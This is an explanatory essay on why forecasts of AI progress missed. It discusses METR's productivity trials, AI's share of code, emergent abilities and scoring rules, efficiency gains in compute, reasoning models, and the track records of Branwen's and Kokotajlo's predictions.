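Hinton has since said that he thought too narrowly about image analysis and was wrong about the speed, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still believes he was right about the direction, because AI is making radiologists more efficient and more accurate. The resident in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Training a radiologist takes about a decade after college, so hospitals would be short of radiologists now if medical schools had followed Hinton's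 advice.

### METR's trial of programmers

Language models do so well on coding tests that they seem likely to be useful for programming. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR with a randomised trial. They paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, which the programmers had worked on for five years on average.

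Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, they could not save the easy ones for AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

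The table shows the forecasts and the result for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI made the programmers 19% slower. The experts had seen a detailed description of the trial, and METR had offered them money for accurate answers, but they were further off than the programmers. The programmers' estimate is more troubling, because they had just done the work and still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer and were wrong only about AI's effect on the total time.

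Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's work. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, presumably because they needed less help with those.

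The trial had only sixteen programmers, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. These programmers were also unusually hard to help because they knew their projects so well. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is better evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them than that AI slows programmers in general.

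METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust these figures. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and more programmers were refusing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The missing tasks were therefore the ones where AI would have helped most, so the true saving was probably larger.

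METR's later evidence points to bigger gains but is less rigorous. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median reported gain was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Anthropic's newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the total time saved by using AI is unknown. The experts' forecast that AI would save nearly 40% of the time was badly wrong for the tools of early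 2025, but it may well be right for those of late 2026.

### The share of code that AI writes

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said it might be writing essentially all code in 12 months, by March 2026. He expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and whether a design was secure, so he was not predicting that they would lose their jobs by then.

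He did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put the share at about 20% to 40% in most companies other than Anthropic.

If he meant his own company, he was much closer. Fortune considered the prediction largely true there, and mentioned Anthropic's claim that Claude had written almost all of its product Claude Cowork. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* also used this more generous reading, but doubted that the prediction had come true seven months after he made it. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) supports that doubt. It reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared code, in May 2026. The share had risen from the low single digits before February 2025, but apparently still fell short of 90% eight months after the deadline.

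Anthropic produced these figures and sells the model they describe. The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of work. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but were slower. Infobae reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR called this very weak evidence and estimated that the pace of the company's overall progress had only about doubled.

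### Reliability over many steps

Most jobs consist of many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If a job has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole job right with probability *p*²⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | about 14 |
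| 99% | 82% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 |

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time does very well on tests of single steps, but it fails nearly two in three jobs that require 20 correct steps in a row. It can still produce a good demonstration, which needs only one success. Raising its accuracy from 95% to 99% looks like a small gain on a benchmark but more than doubles the number of these jobs it completes.

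Independence is a simplification, because people and AI systems can check their work and try again. Suppose that a check catches nine in ten of the errors, never rejects correct work, and allows one more attempt with the same 95% chance. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.993

and the whole job succeeds 86% of the time instead of 36%. But checking takes time, and in METR's first trial it was one of the places where the expected saving went.

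Failures also cluster, because some tasks are hard for reasons other than length. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. If its chance of going wrong were the same in every minute of work, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes. The Decoder reported an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes, so the model was less dependable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

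OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how uneven AI performance can be within one job. In October its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A researcher who needs all three cannot hand over the whole job just because the agent is good at monitoring. But the agents are improving quickly. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

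### Adoption by firms

Companies also take time to adopt a working tool. They have to compare products, get approval from their lawyers and security staff, and run a small trial. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used differences in how long firms took to adopt AI coding tools to measure the tools' effects. They followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters with those that adopted later or not at all.

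By March 2026, 95% of these firms had introduced coding agents, but agents accounted for only 10.8% of the code changes submitted for approval, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Adoption is probably slower elsewhere, since these firms have engineering teams and already pay for software that analyses their work.

After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code had to wait for human reviewers. Average review time rose from 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, and the share of submissions that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. Their data end in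 March 2026, so they provide little evidence about models released since.

### Whether usefulness always comes late

Models may become impressive quickly but take longer to become useful, which would reconcile these cases with the benchmark record. Driverless taxis and radiology fit this explanation well. The case of the programmers fit it in 2025 but may no longer.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing eight times a year in the first part of 2026. Forecasters who follow AI closely had guessed far too low for 2025. Some customers may be paying for experiments they will later drop, but spending is unlikely to grow this fast for three years unless the products are useful.

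The slow schedule seems to apply mainly to work that AI must do without supervision. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph or a short program can read the result and throw it away, so a model that is right four times in five may already be worth paying for. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no such chance to reject the car's mistakes. Hinton and the car companies were forecasting unsupervised work, in which the last few errors matter most.

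Even with driverless taxis, progress can be sudden once errors become rare enough. It took more than eight years to get from Steve Mahan's ride in Austin to 50,000 paid rides a week, and less than two more to reach 500,000. Anyone who saw the broken promises of 2021 and predicted that driverless taxis would remain a novelty would have guessed too low for 2026.

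## Why growth in computing did not reveal which abilities would appear

After 2020, developers increased training compute steadily enough that anyone could have extended the trend, but forecasters still misjudged what the models would be able to do. Models improved faster than their compute implied because better methods used it more efficiently. Scores on a single test could stay near chance and then rise steeply while loss fell smoothly. People also kept finding ways to get more out of models after training. Two writers who took scaling seriously in 2020 and 2021 did better than most forecasters, but they also had to guess at particular abilities.

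### Compute and efficiency

The largest training runs have used about five times as much compute each year. Meanwhile, researchers have improved the networks, the data and the training methods, so a given result takes less compute than it used to. The two gains multiply. Suppose efficiency triples every year. After three years a developer has

5³ × 3³ = 125 × 27 = 3,375

times as much effective compute, which is what someone using the old methods would need for the same result. A forecaster who counts only the growth in compute expects 125 times as much, and is too low by a factor of 27. She would expect to wait about five years for a model that arrives in three. By Kaplan's formula, 27 times the compute lowers the loss by about 15%.

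Tripling is close to the usual estimate, but that estimate is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given result halves roughly every eight months. The ten statistical models that did best in its tests gave a median of 7.8 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The table shows what these figures and two slower rates imply.

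| Assumption | Efficiency gain in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 1.5 months | 256 times | 17 million times |
| Halves every 7.8 months | 2.9 times | 25 times |
| Halves every 17.6 months | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 20-fold gain in ten years (small models) | 1.35 times | 2.5 times |
| 30% a year | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |

Nobody believes the top row, but it shows how little the historical data can rule out.

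*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. It compares a 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, with experiments on small models. For models trained with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that ordinary progress in computer chips would bring.

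The difference arises because the most valuable discoveries help large models more than small ones. At the compute levels of 2023, switching from the LSTM, an older running-summary design, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Chinchilla's better balance between size and data accounts for most of the rest. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, the transformer would contribute a factor of about 760 and everything else together a factor of 13.

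So the threefold rate may be an average of the gains from two big discoveries, made in 2017 and 2022, that became more valuable as developers spent more. Extending that rate into the future assumes that comparable discoveries will continue. Anyone who tested the transformer only in small models would also have underestimated it.

Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast shows how much a wrong rate of efficiency gains can distort a prediction. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. But she assumed efficiency gains of about 30% a year, based mainly on a study of image recognition, and Alexander puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%, so her figure for effective compute would be 65 times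 too low. Alexander's 200% is the same uncertain threefold rate, but even the low end of the 2024 estimate is above 30%.

### Why loss says little about any one ability

A forecaster who got effective compute exactly right could have predicted a model's loss but would still have had to guess what the model could do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues called this combination paradoxical in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models because the investment looks safe, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to know what the companies will release.

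The 2022 paper "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" compared the problem to weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day, and a language model's average performance over many tasks is likewise easier to predict than its performance on one. Each task is a tiny part of what the model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

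*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern Branwen, gives an example of how little a new ability can change the loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that does not understand pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she". Guessing adds one bit to its loss (the unit when the logarithm has base 2). The sentence has more than 70 characters, so always getting the pronoun right lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Any reader would notice a wrong pronoun, even though it hardly changes the loss. The forecaster also can't tell whether a small fall in loss came from better pronouns, arithmetic or spelling.

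Three-digit addition is one of Ganguli and colleagues' main examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of these sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. When Google scaled up a language model, the share of its generated programs that worked rose very little over a hundredfold increase in size to 68 billion parameters, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled to 138 billion.

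Forecasters also cannot predict a score on a task that nobody has thought of trying. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to talk about anything. Ganguli and colleagues tried language models as recommendation systems and were surprised to find that the models worked better as they got larger, even with very little data on the task.

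### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Scores stay at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it.

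The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared. For the two that involve written-out steps, it gives the scale at which writing out the steps began to help. LaMDA is a family of Google models.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition with written-out steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
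| Math word problems with a chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold for a given ability can vary between models. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds, and Chinchilla scored above chance on many MMLU subjects with 70 billion parameters, whereas Gopher had needed 280 billion.

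Word in Context, the last row, tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was its design, in which the model reads only from left to right. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design but did better than guessing because it was larger. Even the researchers who built GPT-3 had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw. A forecaster who followed their reasoning would have expected no progress until the design changed.

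### The scoring rule

In 2023, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models improve smoothly and that the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score them.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

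| Accuracy per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises gradually, while the last column goes from near failure to success in most cases. A researcher who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

This works quite well for three-digit addition. If every sum has three digits, each digit is one token, and the digits are independent, GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that it got 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. That is a fairly steady climb, given that the last step is a 13-fold increase in model size.

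Small tests make abilities seem to appear more suddenly. A model that solves one problem in 200 will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time, so it looks as if it can't do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional arithmetic problems and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models they could test did better than chance. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores rose smoothly with model size.

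"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the option the model rates most likely is correct. Replacing the second rule with the Brier score, which gives credit for moving probability towards the right answer, removed the apparent jumps in LaMDA's performance.

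### What the scoring rule does not explain

People who use a model usually need the whole answer to be correct. Jason Wei, lead author of the paper on emergent abilities, has argued that only the right answer matters for something like arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. An accountant can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct. The jump in usefulness is therefore real, even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

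Gradual improvement helps a forecaster only if she can measure it and knows how it translates into scores. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but they couldn't tell from this when the scores would rise. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when.

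The formula is also only approximate because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, tokens are not independent, and an early mistake tends to spoil what follows. Many emergent abilities involve choosing one option, so there is no long answer in which errors could accumulate. For those, the Stanford explanation is that a small shift in probability can change which option is most probable. That explains a sudden change on one question, but the score on a whole benchmark jumps only if many answers change at about the same model size. Some apparent jumps may also come from gaps in the data, because developers train few very large models and nobody knows what one of intermediate size would have scored.

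Later work has not settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of scoring rules and instead uses continuous measurements of the models' internal workings. It still reports sudden changes in small models, but the result may not apply to large ones. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

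Schaeffer later worked on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which starts from the observation that loss is highly predictable while particular abilities are not. Multiple-choice tests show one reason. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 20% to the right option and 15% to the most likely wrong one, with the rest spread over other words. Its answer is marked correct. A larger model assigns 35% to the right option and 40% to the wrong one, so its answer is marked wrong even though it is much better at predicting the right option. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

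When small models occasionally show a skill, more testing can help predict how it will grow. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail all of a hundred attempts but succeed about ten times in 10,000. Measuring these low success rates gives researchers a curve to extend to larger models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's programming. More testing doesn't help with methods that do nothing for small models, which included several of the most important methods of recent years.

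### Gains after training

Some techniques at first seemed to help only large models, so anyone who tried them on a small one would reasonably have dropped them. The clearest case is chain-of-thought prompting, which in Wei and colleagues' data did not beat ordinary prompting until models had about 100 billion parameters. Training a model to follow written instructions lowered scores in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them only near 100 billion, although other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. Asking a model to judge whether its own answer was true measured its confidence better than simpler methods did, but only at the largest size tested, 52 billion parameters.

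Once they work, methods such as writing out intermediate steps can improve a model's performance as much as an enormous increase in size. A LaMDA model with 40 million parameters began to benefit from writing out its steps on eight-digit sums. Without written steps, GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters, 325 times as many, to begin solving three-digit sums, an easier task. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because researchers had specially trained LaMDA to write the steps and had given GPT-3 only a few examples.

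Minerva allows a fairer comparison because both gains come from the same family of models on the same test. Voting among many attempts added more than twice as many points on MATH as a nearly ninefold increase in model size. Tools can also raise scores considerably. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4 scored about 69.7% on MATH when it could run code, compared with 53.9% for an earlier method without code. Adding answer-checking and voting among many attempts raised the score to 84.3%.

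The largest measured gain in writing came from InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its output to GPT-3's even when the InstructGPT model was less than a hundredth the size, and so should have been far worse by the measure most forecasters were tracking.

A model's score is therefore only a lower limit on what it can do. Forecasters in 2021 had little reason to think models could do much better than they scored, because the methods that would reveal this were mostly unknown or untested on full-size models.

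### The reasoning models of late 2024

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, in December. Developers call these reasoning models because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer. To train one, a developer gives it problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts it to make the successful ones more likely. This training improves the written steps, while chain-of-thought prompting only gets a model to produce them. The model learns to check its work and to abandon approaches that aren't working.

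A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it generates. If it has 100 billion parameters, a 100-token answer takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. If it first generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 200 times as much. That is less than a billionth of the compute in a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so this extra computation does not show up on a chart of training compute.

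Earlier trend lines, based on models that answered almost immediately, plotted scores against training compute, or against dates on the assumption that compute would keep growing at its usual pace. Reasoning models also used compute to work through a problem before answering, and developers could increase this second input very quickly because they had previously used so little of it. The gains were largest on tasks whose answers a program could check, such as FrontierMath, where o3's reported score was far above any earlier model's.

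Reasoning models probably don't fully explain the faster progress. Epoch AI estimates that its capabilities index began growing faster in April 2024, five months before o1, but the scores are noisy, so that date could easily be off by several months.

### Branwen's essays on scaling

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen argued that larger neural networks, trained on more data, would keep gaining new abilities without any fundamental change in method. Many researchers thought this absurd. He has since edited the essay, so some of its wording may be later than 2020, but its central calculation uses figures published that year.

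He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, then extended the scaling law to a hypothetical GPT-4 with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute and got 1.24. His claim that GPT-3 had halved the loss is wrong, because he used a base-2 logarithm for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for the others. With natural logarithms throughout, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, and the fall to GPT-3 is about 25%. The correction strengthens his argument, because the projected 28% fall from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then be slightly larger than the fall that produced GPT-3's surprising abilities.

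He then asked what abilities the lower loss would bring. He answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did. He also knew of no one who had made a quantitative prediction that GPT-3's abilities would appear when they did.

His general expectation was right, since both scaling and the gains continued. His main error was to think that few organisations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he listed several organisations that had built similar models.

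That second essay, from May 2022, makes more specific forecasts for the following two years, and Branwen has since added his own verdicts to some of them:

- He expected striking gains from having models write out their thoughts and train on their own best answers. By 2025 he thought these gains were still coming.
- He thought automated theorem proving might be near a sudden advance. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in 2025, a year after his two-year period ended.
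- He predicted no major progress in driverless cars. By May 2024, the end of the period, Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, so he was probably too pessimistic.
- He expected very large vision models to become resistant to images altered to fool them. In 2025 he called this unproven and said researchers had mostly stopped working on it.
- He thought the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. ChatGPT appeared six months later and frightened them into doing exactly that.

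Branwen calls the last of these his "most important wrong prediction". He says he doesn't feel bad about it, because nobody, even at OpenAI, had foreseen that a somewhat better InstructGPT in a convenient web page would become so popular. That seems fair, since the change was in how many people used the technology, which no scaling law could have predicted.

The essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* considers the same argument from falling loss and reaches the opposite conclusion, that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It allows that they would get better at producing text that merely sounds like abstract reasoning. One could defend the forecast by saying that later models only sound clever, but that is hard to say of a model that solves new olympiad problems. Both writers accepted that loss would keep falling,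 so the loss curve could not show which of them was right about the consequences.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It tells a year-by-year story from 2022 to 2026, with each year following from the last. He expected real events to diverge from it quickly.

In his story, companies turn text predictors into chatbots in 2022, and excitement about AI becomes "insane" in 2023. By 2024 the models write notes to themselves as they work, though unreliably. In 2025 making models bigger goes out of fashion, and developers let them "run longer" before answering instead. AI assistants become useful in 2026. He got the order of events right and most of the dates roughly right, including the move to longer reasoning, which made other people's trend-based forecasts wrong.

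*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 claims about the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The scorer spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough. Overall, he thought the technical claims did better than the social ones and the scenario was too cautious about AI's future abilities. One of the claims that most impressed him was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that year, so the forecast, made three years earlier, was very close.

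The scorer was also impressed by the claim that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, counts that as a miss because developers did train some. Her interview with Kokotajlo covers his other errors, which include both overestimates and underestimates. He expected a flood of AI propaganda that would help split the internet into separate political territories, but now thinks he was probably wrong. New chip factories took longer than he had assumed, and the chip shortage continued. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, which he now considers too low.

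Some events came sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024, and that an AI system played the negotiation game Diplomacy well that same year, not in 2025. Diplomacy mattered to the scenario because Kokotajlo thought developers would turn chatbots into useful assistants by training them on games through trial and error. Trial-and-error training did produce assistants, but developers used mathematics, coding and web research instead of games.

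He did multiply the gains in efficiency. He wrote that by 2025, training a giant model would take a tenth of the compute it took in 2020, and that compute would cost a tenth as much, so a billion-dollar model would cost $10 million. But if the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls about 180-fold in five years, not tenfold. His low estimate may be one reason his scenario was too cautious about abilities.

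Kokotajlo told Collier that he had used the compute trend to estimate how large models would become, and had otherwise kept asking what the obvious next step would be. For example, a program that predicts text well can become a chatbot, and a chatbot that writes notes to itself can work on longer problems. His best predictions came from thinking about what developers would do with the models, though he admits he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

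Both writers are well known partly because they turned out to be right, so their success can't show how well believers in scaling did on average. Kokotajlo recalls a few people at OpenAI and Anthropic who expected AGI to have arrived by now. He thinks far more people made the opposite mistake of dismissing AGI as science fiction, but nobody has counted either group.

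## Why forecasters misjudged the evidence they had

Nobody could have predicted GPT-4's abilities from a loss curve, but some of the forecasting errors of 2021 and 2022 had more ordinary causes. Forecasters rarely found out how accurate they had been, gave ranges that were too narrow, kept their predictions close to the latest score, and assumed that whatever people find hard would also be hard for machines. Faulty and saturated benchmarks also made trends harder to follow. These causes help explain why forecasts were wrong, but are less useful for explaining whether they were too high or too low. Forecasters underestimated test scores and revenue but overestimated several other things.

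### Missing feedback

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons independent of their 95 dates to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI. Psychologists had already studied which tasks experts judge well, and Armstrong and Sotala condensed this research into ten conditions. The table applies five of them to two kinds of AI forecast.

| Experts judge well when | Date of human-level AI | Next year's benchmark score |
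|---|---|---|
| they soon learn whether they were right | No answer until it arrives | An answer every year |
| the task repeats | Happens once | Same question, new models |
| they agree on what they are looking at | No agreed definition | Fixed questions and scoring rules |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | Mostly personal judgement | Past scores to extend |
| they can split the problem into parts | Possible but uncommon | Possible, as Steinhardt's list showed |

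Feedback is one of the most important of the ten conditions, and expert judgement gets much worse when feedback is late or missing. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance finds out the next day whether it rained, but a researcher who expects human-level AI in 2047 may retire before finding out whether the prediction was right. Armstrong and Sotala thought only one condition clearly favours people who predict such dates, which is that some errors are expected.

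The paper also separates progress that takes work and money from progress that needs a new idea. Companies estimate video game release dates fairly well, even though games involve plenty of creative work, but mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. People who forecast that human-level AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power assume that only work and money are missing, often without giving an argument for it.

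There is some evidence that feedback helps. Steinhardt's forecasts were close to the results the year after the 2021 contest, though Hypermind's forecasters had the same feedback and were again far too low on MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND review, warns that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to distant dates. Missing feedback also can't explain why forecasts of test scores were low, since forecasters who never learn from their mistakes could guess too high or too low.

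### Ranges that are too narrow

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. They were to answer half with a probability and the other half with a range they were 90% sure would contain the correct answer. He offered to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their forecasts, which would give them the feedback that most forecasters lack.

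Three months after readers submitted their forecasts, it was too early to score any of them, but Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could already tell that many were wrong. For one question, readers gave a range for the share of participants in a programming contest that the best AI system would beat. Ranges of 50% to 70% and 80% to 95%, for example, can't both be right. The readers' ranges overlapped so little that at most half could contain the result, whatever it turned out to be. Yet each reader claimed to be 90% sure that their range would contain it, and anyone in doubt could have answered 0% to 100%.

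Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, which suggests it was not an accident. He saw it both in people who expect AI to put everyone out of work and in people who think language models will never be useful.

Other groups have done better. The AI Digest respondents' ranges for 2025 benchmarks were about the right width, although only a minority gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the tasks that experts dated in the 2016 survey and finds that the experts' 90% ranges had failed only once. The exception was the video game *Angry Birds*, at which they had been 90% sure AI would beat people by then. A group's combined range can be wide simply because its members disagree, so the group can be well calibrated even if most of its members are overconfident.

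### Staying close to the latest score

AI forecasters may have been prone to anchoring, the habit of keeping an estimate too close to a number seen beforehand, but the evidence is circumstantial. One participant suspected that Hypermind pulled guesses down by displaying the current score, and in the 2025 survey many people doubled or tripled a revenue figure that was already out of date. None of these contests appears to have run a proper test, which would involve hiding the current figure from half of the forecasters.

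People can also guess too low by extending recent progress in a straight line. Suppose each new model doubles the odds of a correct answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The last column of the table extends the gain between the first two models in a straight line.

| Model | Actual score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | |
| Second | 13% | |
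| Third | 23% | 19% |
| Fourth | 38% | 25% |
| Fifth | 55% | 31% |
| Sixth | 71% | 37% |
| Seventh | 83% | 43% |

A straight line through the early scores is soon far too low, even though the odds keep improving at the same rate. Extending the 17-point gain from the fourth model to the fifth gives 89% for the seventh, which is too high. Straight-line forecasts of MATH scores were too low before Minerva and too high after it. Forecasting in odds avoids both errors if the odds improve steadily, but nobody can know whether they will on a new test.

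Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues more broadly against relying on trends. It grants that trends are often the more reliable guide for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But they are little help with tasks AI cannot do at all, which it predicts will produce most of the future economic gains. A forecaster who only extends existing trends is therefore likely to underestimate AI's impact. The argument is plausible, but forecasts about tasks AI cannot yet do are harder to check because there are no past scores to compare them with.

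Forecasters may also keep their predictions close to one another's. When Ajeya Cotra made her ten predictions for 2026, people whose views she respects told her the predictions were probably somewhat too bold, according to Planned Obsolescence. By August, milestones were arriving faster than she had predicted.

### Judging machines by what people find hard

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

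Several of the people who made the worst forecasts ignored this advice. The researcher who called MATH a pointless benchmark was thinking of problems that defeat clever students, and some people who underestimated scores on Cybench had focused on how hard the hacking tasks were. The companies that promised driverless taxis made the reverse mistake with driving, which most adults learn in a few months.

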